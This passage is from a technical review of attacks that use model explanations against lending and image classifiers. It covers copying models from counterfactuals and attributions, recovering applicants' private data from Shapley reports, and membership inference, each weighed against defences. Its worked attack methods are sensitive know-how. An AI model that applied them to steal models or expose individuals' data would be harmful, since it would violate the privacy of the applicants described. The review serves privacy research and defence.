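| Income above £40,000, debt up to £14,000 | £70,000, £7,000: approved | None |
| Income above £40,000, debt above £14,000 | £70,000, £17,000: refused | None |

Five requests are enough to recover the tree and prove that the copy is complete, which a high score on test records cannot do. The number of requests can grow quickly when thresholds on different features form a grid. With ten thresholds per feature, the worst case is 2,661 requests for three features and 322,101 for five.

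Khouna and colleagues also recovered random forests as single equivalent trees. The number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because the trees in a large forest partly repeat each other. But they ran the forest experiments on criminal-risk records with only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so the results are weak evidence about forests that use dozens of numeric features.

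The attack also requires a service that returns the exact nearest counterfactual within any region the caller chooses, and Magara and colleagues note that deployed services rarely do this. A tool that lets applicants rule out changes they cannot make would come closer to doing so. Returning approximate counterfactuals is not a reliable defence, however. When Khouna and colleagues reran the attacks that train a surrogate, approximate counterfactuals produced better copies than exact ones because they were more varied.

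### What attributions add to an attack

A feature attribution can guide the next query, though it does not mark a point on the boundary. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) builds an attack around two common tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs near one record. It usually sorts numeric features into bins first, and returns the edges of the record's bins along with the weights.

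The attacker starts with one to five known records per class and requests a decision and an explanation for each. He takes the three features with the largest attributions and changes them one at a time. With LIME he moves the value just past the edge of its bin, and with SHAP he moves it by a fixed step. He then submits the altered records, repeats the process and trains a surrogate on all the labels.

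After 1,000 queries on the census records, a copy of a logistic regression matched the original on 99.8% of test records, and a copy of a decision tree matched on 93.7%. Path-finding took 18,323 queries on such a tree but recovered it exactly. On breast cancer records, 100 queries produced a copy of a logistic regression with a 99.2% match. Equation solving should take only 31 queries on that model if the service returns exact scores, since the model has 30 features and two classes. Oksuz and colleagues guessed that it would take several hundred. AUTOLYCUS needs no scores, so it is useful mainly where the service withholds them.

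These results do not show how much the explanations contributed, because the attack also used well-chosen queries. Magara and colleagues separated the two effects by rerunning AUTOLYCUS on six datasets and five types of model, changing one component at a time.

They first replaced the three features with the largest attributions with three random ones. On average, the rankings did not improve fidelity, which was 0.16 percentage points lower with SHAP's ranking than with random features and 0.64 points lower with LIME's. Individual results varied in both directions, by up to about 15 points.

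LIME's bin edges did raise fidelity, by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points for a logistic regression that sorted records into crops. But by default, LIME computes these edges from a background dataset, not from the model. It places them at the quartiles, so an income edge might mark the level below which a quarter of past applicants fell. An attacker with a sample of similar applicants can compute nearly the same edges. In the 12 cases where edges clearly helped, the attacker's own edges worked as well as the service's. For the crop model, one record per class was enough to compute them. The service's edges were clearly better, by 5.4 points, only when the attacker's sample lacked most of the classes.

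Magara and colleagues then built an attack that requests no explanations. It computes its own edges, spreads its queries more widely and searches between records with different labels. Its fidelity was 7 points higher than that of AUTOLYCUS with full explanations on datasets with numeric features, and 2.5 points lower on purely categorical data. For the default tools and simple models in this study, attributions therefore leaked almost no additional information once the attacker had a suitable sample.

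Attribution values can also reveal a linear model's weights directly, which the ranking test does not cover. Suppose the weighted-sum lender from the first section measures attributions against a reference applicant whose details it keeps secret. Income contributes −60 points for an applicant who earns £30,000 and −40 for one who earns £40,000. The difference is 20 points for £10,000, so the weight is 2 points per £1,000. If two applications differ in every feature, the same subtraction gives every weight. Exact weights require exact attributions of the score, and approximate attributions or attributions of probabilities give less precise ones.

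Attributions give little help in copying some models. In the AUTOLYCUS experiments, LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels were useless for copying image classifiers, because a single pixel rarely affects the decision. Deep trees were also hard to copy. The census tree had more than 20 levels, and the search missed branches that neither the starting records nor the explanations led to.

An attacker can make better use of maps that score whole regions of an image by training the copy to reproduce them along with the predictions. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, described in the review by Oksuz and colleagues, this raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on small photographs.

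### Explanations that attackers compute themselves

An explanation describes how a model's answers vary with its inputs, so anyone who can submit enough inputs can compute one. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP work this way, using only the model's answers. If the lender returned applicants' totals but no explanations, an attacker could submit (3, 2), (3.1, 2) and (3, 2.1) and receive 8, 8.2 and 8.1. The changes of 0.2 and 0.1, divided by the step of 0.1, give the gradient (2, 1). For an image of 784 pixels, this method needs 785 scores to compute one gradient.

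An attacker can copy a linear rule without a counterfactual, using only the lender's decisions. Starting from (3, 2), the attacker raises income alone until the lender approves, at (4, 2), and then savings alone, at (3, 4). These two points determine the line between refusal and approval. Finding each point by repeatedly halving the search range takes about ten queries, so a rule with 50 features would take roughly 500. Refusing to give counterfactuals therefore hardly protects a linear rule, although it means that copying one with 50 features takes about 500 times as many queries.

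The attacker can also train a rough copy from decisions and compute explanations of the copy. In image experiments covered by the review, these explanations kept part of the advantage of real ones. A counterfactual or a gradient replaces many more queries when the model is complex, so withholding explanations protects complex models better.

### Noise, query limits and detection

Many lenders cannot stop explaining refusals, and the EU's Court of Justice has endorsed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated credit assessments. A lender can instead add noise to the counterfactuals. In *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network with differential privacy to generate counterfactuals. They then tried to copy a model that classified districts by whether their house prices were above or below the median.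 The table shows how often the copy's predictions matched the original's.

| Noise in the explainer | 50 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 72% |

At the highest noise level and 50 queries, the copy did no better than guessing, which would match about half the time because half of the districts lie on each side of the median. After 1,000 queries, the defence lowered agreement by only 8 points. The noise also made the explanations much less useful. Following a counterfactual raised the model's probability of the desired result by an average of 0.488 without noise, but by only 0.055 at the highest noise level. An applicant with a 30% chance of approval would therefore end up at about 36% instead of 79%. The attacker received counterfactuals in all the tests, so they do not show how much of the remaining 72% agreement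 he could have reached from decisions alone.

Adding noise while training the model itself gave some extra protection. The lowest level of noise reduced the best agreement from 80% to 76%, and to 70% when combined with noise in the explainer. On a second dataset, where the model used brain recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open, the highest level of noise lowered the model's accuracy from 94% to 85%. Differential privacy is better suited to preventing counterfactuals from revealing who was in the training data.

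Adding noise to explanations can help the attacker. In the AUTOLYCUS tests, Oksuz and colleagues shifted LIME's bin edges by a new random amount for each query, and the copies improved because the queries became more varied. An attacker who uses the edges only to choose the next query does not need them to be accurate. Larger shifts produced impossible values and would have misled honest users before stopping the attack. Yan and colleagues perturbed image explanations, which changed their attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 points.

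A lender that tests a defence has to assume an attacker who knows about it and changes method. Withholding LIME's edges looks like a strong defence when tested only against AUTOLYCUS, where it cut fidelity on the crop model from 80.4% to 39.5%. But Magara and colleagues' attack, which uses no explanations, reached 91.6% on the same model.

Noise makes an audit harder too. The man and the woman in the opening example received counterfactuals that differed by £2,000 of income. If the service shifted each answer at random by several thousand pounds, a single pair would no longer reveal that difference. The auditor could average the results of many pairs, and a copier could repeat each query and average the answers if the service added new noise each time. Averaging 100 answers reduces the typical error to a tenth of that of a single answer.

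Query limits do not stop attacks that need only one or two answers. They slow other attacks, but a caller can spread queries over several accounts, and a limit strict enough to prevent copying would also prevent an audit.

A lender can also look for suspicious query patterns. PRADA, a detector from 2019, flags callers whose queries have an unusual distribution. In their review, Oksuz and colleagues rate the evidence for such detectors and for query limits as partial or indirect where explanations are involved. Attacks that use few counterfactuals can look like ordinary use. For example, an attacker who submits a counterfactual as a new query does the same thing as an honest applicant who follows the lender's advice and reapplies.

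Auditors' queries look more suspicious than such an attacker's, because their paired tests use invented applicants, many of them close to the approval threshold. A lender that relies on detection has to exempt the auditor, so it must know which queries are the auditor's.

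## Shapley reports from Google, Microsoft and IBM tools: recovering a customer's data

Explanations can also reveal data about the people they describe. In the first section's example, a thief used his own queries to learn how the lender's explanations vary with the inputs, then stole one applicant's report from her broker's mailbox. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested how much of an applicant's data such a thief could recover.

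A company may also pass its reports to an outside firm that checks the model for bias or errors, and customers may post theirs on social media. The demonstrations of IBM's toolkit and of SHAP printed the customer's features beside the Shapley values, so anyone who sees such a report can read the data without an attack. Luo and colleagues studied reports that contain only the Shapley values, like the one in Google's demonstration.

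### Exact recovery from a linear model

The Shapley value $s_i$ of feature $i$ averages the change in the score when that feature switches from the reference value $x_i^0$ to the applicant's value $x_i$. In a linear model with weight $w_i$, that change is always $w_i(x_i - x_i^0)$, whichever other features have already switched. The average is therefore the same number, and anyone can solve for the private input:

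$$s_i = w_i(x_i - x_i^0) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_i = x_i^0 + \frac{s_i}{w_i}$$

Suppose the lender's score rises by 0.5 points for every £1,000 of income, and the reference applicant earns £40,000. In the stolen report, income has a Shapley value of −4. Dividing −4 by 0.5 gives −8, so the applicant earns £32,000, which is £8,000 less than the reference applicant.

The thief can find a feature's weight as someone copying the model would, by submitting two applications of his own and comparing their attributions. The same two applications give him the reference value, at which the Shapley value is zero. If an income of £50,000 has a Shapley value of +5 and each £1,000 adds 0.5 points, the reference income is £40,000. The only features he can't recover are those with a weight of zero, because their Shapley values are zero for everyone.

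In *Mitigation and Evaluation the Risk of Feature Inference Attack*, Toma and Kikuchi prove that an attacker can recover the inputs of a linear model exactly. The attacker fits a linear regression that predicts the inputs from their Shapley values, and needs more records than the model has features to do so. On census data, an attacker with 1,600 records recovered all 14 features with a success rate of 100%.

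### Two attacks on more complex models

When features interact, an attacker can no longer work out a feature from its Shapley value alone, because that value also depends on the other features. In the first section's scoring example, an income of £30,000 had a Shapley value of −70 for an applicant with £12,000 of debt. With the reference applicant's debt of £4,000, the same income would have had a value of −60. The attacker must either use all the Shapley values together or accept an approximate answer, and Luo and colleagues built an attack of each kind.

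One attacker already has similar records, as a rival bank would. He submits them to the service, collects their Shapley values and trains a small neural network to predict a record from its full list of values. He then runs the network on the stolen report to predict the customer's record.

The other attacker has no data, so he invents records by drawing each feature at random. For each feature, he picks the invented records whose Shapley values are closest to the one in the report and averages their inputs. Suppose the report gives income a value of −4, and the invented applicants with values near −4 earn between £25,000 and £39,000. He takes their average, perhaps £32,000, as his estimate. If their incomes range from £5,000 to £95,000, the Shapley value is a poor guide to income and he makes no estimate. In the experiments, he made no estimate when the inputs spread over more than 40% of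 the feature's range.

Luo and colleagues trained neural networks, random forests, boosted trees (in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it) and support-vector machines with curved boundaries between classes. The six real datasets covered census incomes, bank marketing, credit cards, hospital readmissions, truck faults and insurance. The team deployed its models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and requested explanations from those services. It ran IBM's tool, a software package, on its own machine, so those results do not concern an IBM cloud service. The attacked reports described people and trucks that were not in the models' training data.

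With 100 queries, the attacker with similar records estimated every feature with an average error of about 10% of its range. If incomes ran from zero to £100,000, his estimates would be off by about £10,000 on average. The attacker with invented records estimated at least 30% of the features in nearly every test, and 28% and 29% in his two worst. His estimates had an average error of about 14%.

The table shows the share of features for which the attacker with invented records made any estimate on Google's service, even a poor one.

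| Data | Neural network, 100 queries | Neural network, 1,600 queries | Random forest, 100 queries | Random forest, 1,600 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 59% | 80% | 45% | 59% |
| Hospital readmissions | 39% | 83% | 28% | 45% |
| Truck faults | 78% | over 99% | 31% | 49% |
| Insurance | 95% | 97% | 32% | 45% |

Neural networks leaked more because their outputs changed smoothly with the important features. A forest's output moves in many small jumps, so similar Shapley values can come from very different inputs.

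The attacker's average error has to be compared with the error of guessing without the reports. In one comparison on the census records, the attacker with similar records had an error of 7.7%, against 19.3% for drawing values at random from those records. Random drawing is a weak baseline, since always guessing the median can have as little as half the error. But the median would still have been off by at least 9.7% on these records, so the attacker did learn something about the individuals from the stolen reports.

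The features that mattered most to the model leaked most. In an artificial dataset, three features determined the class and nine were noise. The attacker with similar records estimated the three with errors of 4% to 6% and the other nine with errors of 12% to 13%. Income is likely to matter in a lending model, so its Shapley value would vary strongly between applicants.

In a 2024 revision, Luo and colleagues withdrew a theorem that had motivated the attack that uses similar records, because they found an error in its proof. They replaced it with an observation from the experiments that no two records produced the same list of Shapley values. The attacks and their results did not change.

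When Toma and Kikuchi reran both attacks on the census data, nearly all the results were better than guessing. More queries helped the attacker with similar records but not the one with invented records. Luo and colleagues had found that more queries usually improved both attacks.

The evidence on LIME is also mixed. Luo and colleagues' attack had an average error of 18.8% on LIME explanations of the census model, hardly better than random drawing. Toma and Kikuchi (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Record Reconstruction Risk from DPGD-Explain Model Explanations*, found LIME open to the same kind of attack, but they counted how many features the attacker got right instead of measuring the average error. Switching from SHAP to LIME may therefore not protect a lender's customers.

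The services kept offering such explanations after the 2022 results. According to Toma and Kikuchi, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all provided local explanations such as LIME or Shapley values in April 2024.

### Inferring race and sex

An attacker may want only one fact about a customer, such as their sex. If the lender's model uses sex, the report may reveal it directly. For example, if the reference applicant is male and a linear score subtracts 15 points for women, sex has a Shapley value of 0 for each man and −15 for each woman.

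Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested whether removing race and sex from the data prevents an attacker from inferring them from a model's explanations. They trained neural networks on census, criminal-risk, law-school and credit-card records and explained the networks' predictions with four attribution methods. The attacker had similar records that included race and sex, and used them to train a second model to predict both attributes from the explanations.

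The table shows their results as F1 scores, averaged over the four datasets and, for explanations, also over the four methods. An F1 score combines the share of the attacker's positive answers that were right with the share of true cases the attacker found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Attribute inferred | From explanations | From predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Race, used by the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |
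| Sex, used by the model | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Race, removed from the data | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sex, removed from the data | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations expose people more than predictions do, whether or not the model uses race and sex. Their figures support this only for models that do. Once they removed race and sex, an attacker who saw only the predictions did as well on average as one who saw the explanations.

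The scores also make the attack look more successful than it is. If 60% of the people in a dataset are women, an attacker who answers "woman" every time is right in 60% of cases and finds every woman, which gives an F1 score of 0.75. Duddu and Boutet checked that their attack beat guessing on the attacker's own records, but they did not report the score of always giving the same answer. Removing a protected attribute does not guarantee that it stays secret, but these results do not measure how much an explanation adds to the leak.

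### Reconstructing images

A saliency map has the same layout as the image it explains. The map for a photograph of a face may trace the eyes and mouth, so it shows where they are as well as how much they affected the model's prediction.

Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Zhao and colleagues, who trained a neural network to reconstruct an image from the model's prediction and saliency map. As in the Shapley attacks, the attacker had separate training images, could query the model, and obtained other people's explanations from a breach, an interception or social media. The reconstructions were better than those made from predictions alone. They improved when the network kept the map's two-dimensional layout instead of flattening it into a list, and when the service returned separate maps for several classes.

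Withholding the maps did not fully prevent the attack, because Zhao and colleagues approximated them with a model of their own, which could still improve the reconstruction. The harm from a reconstruction depends on the picture. Someone may still be identifiable from a blurred face, and a high similarity score may come mostly from an accurate background.

### Why private training does not protect the applicant

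The applicant's file was not in the training data, so differentially private training gives no guarantee about it. The noise added in training does not hide her income either. Suppose it changes the lender's income weight from 0.5 to 0.48. Her Shapley value becomes 0.48 × (32 − 40) = −3.84. The thief queries the same model, measures a weight of 0.48, and divides −3.84 by it to get −8. He again concludes that she earns £32,000.

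Other methods that stop a model from memorising its training data likewise do not address these attacks. Luo and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The attacks generally became more accurate, because dropout made the model smoother.

A guarantee for the applicant would have to cover the record that the lender explains, limiting how much the report could change if her income were different. Luo and colleagues reject this approach because a strict limit would make everyone's report nearly the same. A looser limit would leave more useful differences between reports but protect the applicant less.

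### Limiting, rounding and blurring reports

The attacks need both a report and a way to query the model, so the lender can restrict either. Query limits offer little protection, since 100 queries were often enough. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating the reports as sensitive data. The lender would encrypt them, give access only to staff who need them, log each access and delete them after a fixed period. Luo and colleagues argue that customers should also have a right to have their explanations forgotten.

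EU data protection law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A report with the applicant's name on it is therefore personal data even if no one attacks it. The attacks matter more when a company has removed the name, because the recovered income, debts and occupation may be enough to identify the applicant.

Auditors face this risk too if they test real applicants' files, but not if they submit invented ones. They have to protect the reports on real applicants as carefully as the files, and should not publish the individual Shapley values as anonymous evidence.

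Luo and colleagues also tested releasing the Shapley values of only the most important features, which limits the share of features an attacker can recover directly. This did not make the features with released values any safer. On the census data, the attack's average error was 8.2% when the service released a fifth of the values and 9.1% when it released them all. The team did not test whether an attacker could infer the remaining features from the recovered ones, which might be possible if, for example, income and occupation are correlated.

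The lender can round the values instead. If it rounds to the nearest 5 points, the applicant's −4 becomes −5, and the thief learns only that she earns between £25,000 and £35,000. Luo and colleagues limited each Shapley value to 5, 10 or 20 possible levels. This weakened the attack with invented records, which works on one feature at a time, but hardly affected the attack with similar records. With five levels for each of 20 features, about 95 trillion different reports are still possible, so the overall pattern can point to a particular kind of applicant.

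As with confidence scores, rounding can hide small differences from an auditor. If the lender's model deducted 2 points from every woman's score, reports rounded to the nearest 5 would show zero for sex. The lender could send customers rounded reports and give the auditor exact values for invented applicants. The auditor could then detect the 2-point deduction without seeing any customer's report, although the exact values would also let the auditor copy a linear model.

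The services' Shapley values already contain some noise because they are estimates. An exact value for a model with 20 features requires scores for about a million combinations, so the services use a sample instead. Google's used at most 50 random orders of the features. This noise gives little protection. When Luo and colleagues reduced the sampling error on the credit-card data from a fifth of the Shapley values' range to zero, the share of features that the attacker with invented records could estimate rose only from 46.9% to 48.2%.

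Deliberate noise can be larger. If the other features are fixed and both the Shapley values and the noise follow bell curves, Luo and colleagues calculate that a value reveals this many bits about its feature:

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the published values and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise in them. If $\sigma_s$ is 4 points and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is 1 point, the result is 2 bits, about as much as learning which quarter of applicants the person belongs to when ranked by income. The leak reaches zero only when the published values are entirely noise, which makes them useless as explanations.

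Toma and Kikuchi measured this trade-off on DPGD-Explain, a method that adds noise while it computes an explanation. Its formal privacy guarantee covers the dataset used to build the explanation, but not the person whose record it explains. On census records, the noise made reconstruction less successful, but the attacker still beat guessing at every setting. The explanations were poor even at an $\varepsilon$ of 10, which gives only a weak guarantee. In one example, the method correctly identified "worst" and "awful" as reasons for classing a film review as negative, but did not do so once noise was added.

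In the same study, the attacker tried to recover which of 500 common words each film review contained. His success rate rose when the method added noise, but that rate is misleading because most reviews contain few of those words, so answering "absent" nearly every time is usually right. Toma and Kikuchi therefore measured how well he could tell present words from absent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In their example, the noise lowered this score from 0.72 to 0.57.

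Someone copying the model can reduce the effect of the noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers, but a thief has only one report about the applicant. To keep it that way, the lender has to store the noisy report and send the same one each time the applicant asks for it.

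## Who was in the training data: membership tests on explanations

The attacks on Shapley reports recover details of the applicant a report describes. Explanations can also help an attacker find out whether a person's record was in the model's training data. The attacker already has the record, perhaps from another leak. He submits it to the lender as a query and looks for signs in the answer that the lender used it in training.

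In the first section's example, membership revealed a person's arrears because the lender had trained only on borrowers in arrears. If it had trained on everyone who ever borrowed, membership would have revealed only that the person once had a loan there. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal risk for the lender as well, because a model that reveals who was in its training data is more likely to count as personal data under EU law.

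Models respond differently to training records because training adjusts the parameters to fit those records. A large model can also overfit, meaning that it fits quirks of individual records that other records don't share. Allana and colleagues identify overfitting as a main cause of membership leakage. An overfitted model is more accurate on training records than on new ones. Suppose a model classifies all its training records correctly but only 75% of new ones. An attacker who knows the correct answers can call every correctly classified record a member. If half of the candidate records are members, the attacker is right about all the members and a quarter of the non-members, or 62.5% of records overall.

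### The variance of a gradient

An attacker who doesn't know the correct answers can use the explanation instead. Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested this with gradients in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019). Training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records. The output changes steeply near the boundary and hardly at all far from it, so training records tend to have small gradients.

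Suppose the log-odds of approval rise by 2 for every £10,000 of income and by 1 for every £10,000 of savings. The gradient of the probability $p$ is then $p(1-p) \times (2, 1)$. An applicant with a probability of 0.5 gets (0.5, 0.25), and one with a probability of 0.98 gets about (0.04, 0.02). Shokri and colleagues measure the variance of a gradient as the sum of its components' squared distances from their mean, which is 0.031 for the first applicant and 0.0002 for the second. An attacker who treats any variance below 0.01 as a sign of membership would call the second applicant a member. This may be wrong, because a rich applicant gets a small gradient whether or not her file was in the training data.

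The attacker sets the threshold using a shadow model, which he trains himself on similar records so that he knows which ones he used. The table shows the six datasets on which Shokri and colleagues tried the attack.

| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Better than guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
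| Photographs in 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs in 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Readmissions of diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The readmission and census models barely overfitted, and no attack worked on them. The photograph models overfitted heavily, but the variance of the gradient fluctuates so much from one image to the next that it hides any difference between training images and other images. The failure on photographs therefore does not show that those models leak nothing about their training images.

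Whether the size of the gradient reveals membership also depends on the number of features. On artificial data, the two were almost unrelated with up to about 100 features, and a relation appeared between 1,000 and 10,000. The shopping data had 600 features and the hospital stays 6,170, while a lending model may have a few dozen.

The gradient added little for an attacker who already saw the model's probabilities. In an earlier version of the work, *Exploiting Transparency Measures for Membership Inference* (2020), having both gave no significant gain over having either one alone. A lender that withholds probabilities but releases gradients can therefore lose much of the protection it expected.

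The attack did no better than guessing when it used explanations from LIME or from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Shokri and colleagues suspected that such methods leak less because they query the model on unrealistic inputs, and they considered this a flaw in the explanations. However, the models in their LIME test had only 1,000 training records each, and at that size the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data.

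### The distance to a counterfactual

If training pushes the boundary away from training records, members should also be further from their counterfactuals. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel tested this in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022), using a single counterfactual per person. The simplest attack labels everyone whose counterfactual is further away than a threshold as a member. But some people are far from the boundary under any model, so they also built an attack that tests whether the distance is unusual for that person.

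The attacker trains, say, 100 shadow models without the person's record and finds her counterfactual under each. Suppose these counterfactuals require between £5,000 and £12,000 more income. If the lender's counterfactual requires £13,000 more, the attacker infers that her record was in the training data. He needs similar records and knowledge of how the lender trains its models and generates counterfactuals, but he doesn't need to know whether she actually repaid.

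The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that he mistakes for members. The table shows the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would also identify 1% of members.

| Data | Counterfactuals from gradient search | From random search | From a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
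| Home-equity loans | 1.35% | 3.72% | 5.13% |
| Census incomes | 1.58% | 0.95% | 1.34% |
| Diabetic patients | 1.13% | 1.59% | None found |

Most of these results are close to guessing. To get the highest one, on home-equity loans, Pawelczyk and colleagues had to reverse the rule and classify people as training members if their counterfactuals were unusually near. They attribute this to generative models' tendency to produce records close to their own training data. A real attacker would have to work out in advance whether near or distant counterfactuals indicate membership.

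### How many accusations are right

Suppose an attacker achieves the 5.13% result on 10,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 are members. He correctly accuses about 51 members and wrongly accuses 90 of the 9,000 others, so about 36% of his accusations are right. If 5,000 of the candidates are members, he correctly accuses about 256 of them and wrongly accuses 50 others with the same attack, so about 84% of his accusations are right.

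Overall accuracy would not show this. With 1,000 members, the attacker classifies 89.6% of the candidates correctly, slightly fewer than he would by accusing nobody. But an accused person is 3.6 times as likely to be a member as a randomly chosen candidate. An attack can also do fairly well on average without giving a confident answer about any one person. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) therefore treats success at a low false-positive rate as the greater violation of privacy.

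Many researchers now report results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This requires a large test set, since one false positive among 1,000 non-members already reaches that rate. Oksuz and colleagues also ask researchers to report how they chose the candidate records. One attack in their review selects records predicted to be vulnerable, so its high success rate applies only to those records.

### Hiding the features that matter

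At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the variance signal looks even weaker. Liu, Wu and colleagues retested it on four image collections in *Please Tell Me More*. On the collection of photographs in 100 classes, an attack that used explanations and the model's outputs found between 0.3% and 0.6% of members, depending on the explanation method, compared with 0.5% for an attack that used only the outputs.

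Another attack uses the explanation to decide which pixels to change in the image. The attacker hides the pixels with the highest attributions, replacing each with a weighted average of its neighbours, and records the model's confidence. He repeats this as he hides more pixels, then does the same starting from the least important ones. Suppose the model's confidence is 99% for a training photograph and 95% for a similar new one. With a tenth of the pixels hidden, it might fall to 60% for the training photograph and 80% for the new one. The attacker trains a classifier on such sequences from a shadow model, then applies it to sequences from the real model.

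In *TIER*, Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026) measured the difference on the same kind of photographs. Hiding the most important fifth of the pixels changed the model's predictions on average by 4.6 for training images and 3.8 for new ones, on a scale where zero means no change. With half of the pixels hidden, the averages were closer, at 8.0 and 7.7, because too little of either image remained.

According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu and colleagues' attack identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the photographs in 100 classes. If 1,000 of 10,000 candidates were members, the attack would correctly identify 22 to 37 of them and wrongly flag nine non-members. As the first section noted, some of this success comes from the repeated queries rather than the explanations.

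Reruns have given very different figures. Sharma and colleagues found only 0.2% to 1.4% of members on the photographs but 12% to 37% on German traffic signs. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) lists about 16% on the photographs and 1% to 2% on the signs for a variant that also uses the model's loss. The results evidently depend as much on the choice of model and training set as on the attack.

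### Fifteen explanation methods compared

Ben Hmida and colleagues compared 15 explanation methods on three image collections. Their attacker sees only the explanations, without labels or confidence scores, and trains a classifier on them to distinguish members from non-members. The table gives the share of members the attacker found among the traffic-sign images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, for seven of the methods. The last two columns show the results after differentially private training and after changes to the explanations.

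| Method | What it returns | No defence | Private training | Changed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Features that suffice to fix the decision | 80.8% | 67.4% | 0% |
| ProtoDash | Representative examples | 53.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged along a path | 43.5% | 0.4% | 15.9% |
| SHAP | Estimated Shapley values | 28.8% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| LIME | Weights of a local linear model | 21.5% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
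| Saliency map | Size of the gradient | 5.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Occlusion | Effect of covering part of the image | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

LIME and SHAP leaked more than the plain gradient here, although such methods had earlier seemed safe. The ranking also changes with the data. Integrated gradients exposed 43.5% of members on the signs but 4.9% on photographs in ten classes.

The high figures depend on the data the attacker has. In the main experiments, he trained his shadow model on a subset of the real model's training images, so he already knew some members, and he took non-members from a different source. When members and non-members came from the same source, the attack found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on the ten-class photographs, using seven of the methods. His classifier in the main experiments may therefore have partly learned to recognise an image's source. In a further test on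 these photographs, the attack still found 0.9% to 9% of members when the attacker knew none of them beforehand.

### Attacks with one query or none

Ezzeddine and colleagues had an attacker use counterfactuals to train shadow models. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attacker's accuracy in membership tests rose from 58% to 77% against a model that predicts from brainwave (EEG) readings whether a person's eyes are open. The share of members the attacker found rose by the same amount. These figures are averages, so they do not show how often the attacker could be nearly certain that a record was in the training data.

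The service in this experiment generated counterfactuals with NICE, which finds the nearest training record with a different decision and copies values from that record into the applicant's, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. The counterfactual the applicant receives therefore contains values from another person's record.

Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* that an attacker can infer who was in the training data without using the model. The attacker collects counterfactuals that the lender has sent to various applicants and treats them as a synthetic copy of the training data. One of the six attacks divides the number of counterfactuals near a candidate's record by the number of nearby records from an ordinary reference sample. Six counterfactuals and two reference records, for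 example, give a ratio of 3, which suggests that the candidate was in the training data. One of the counterfactual methods they studied returns a complete training record, which reveals directly that the record was in the training data.

Query limits do not stop this attack. Submitting invented applicants, which avoids the risk from stolen Shapley reports, does not help here because the counterfactuals still draw on real borrowers' files. The auditor has to protect the collected counterfactuals and should not publish them as evidence.

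An attacker may need only one query per person. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME to estimate a person's distance to the decision boundary. For the applicant at (3, 2) and the rule that 2 × income + savings must reach 10, LIME's local model would ideally have weights of 2 and 1. She is 2 points short, and dividing by the length of the weight vector, √5, gives a distance of 0.89, the same as the distance to her counterfactual. Shokri and colleagues had used only the variance of LIME's output, which discards this information.

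The attacker needs about 30 records whose membership he knows to choose the threshold and its direction, and the attack works best with about 100. Hamdache and colleagues tested it on four tabular and two image datasets and reached success rates of up to 0.95. For the images they also used visual counterfactuals, altered pictures that the model classifies differently. They believe they are the first to use these for membership inference. However, 30 records are too few to reliably set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. If 15 of them are non-members, mistaking just one for a member gives a rate of 6.7%.

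### What private training guarantees and costs

Differentially private training limits how far each record can move the model's parameters and adds noise to every update. The definition in the first section leads directly to a limit on accusations. If $T$ contains every outcome after which the attacker accuses a certain borrower, then

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

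With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, no attacker can find more than 2.7% of members, so the 5.13% result would be impossible. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is about 3,000 and the limit excludes nothing, even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove a similar limit on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of members and non-members whom the attacker classifies correctly:

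$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{2}$$

This gives a limit of 55% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 82% for $\varepsilon = 1$. Both limits hold only if everything the service computes from the training data is private, including the counterfactuals. Private training alone is not enough for ProtoDash, because it selects real examples, and the attack still found 14.2% of members.

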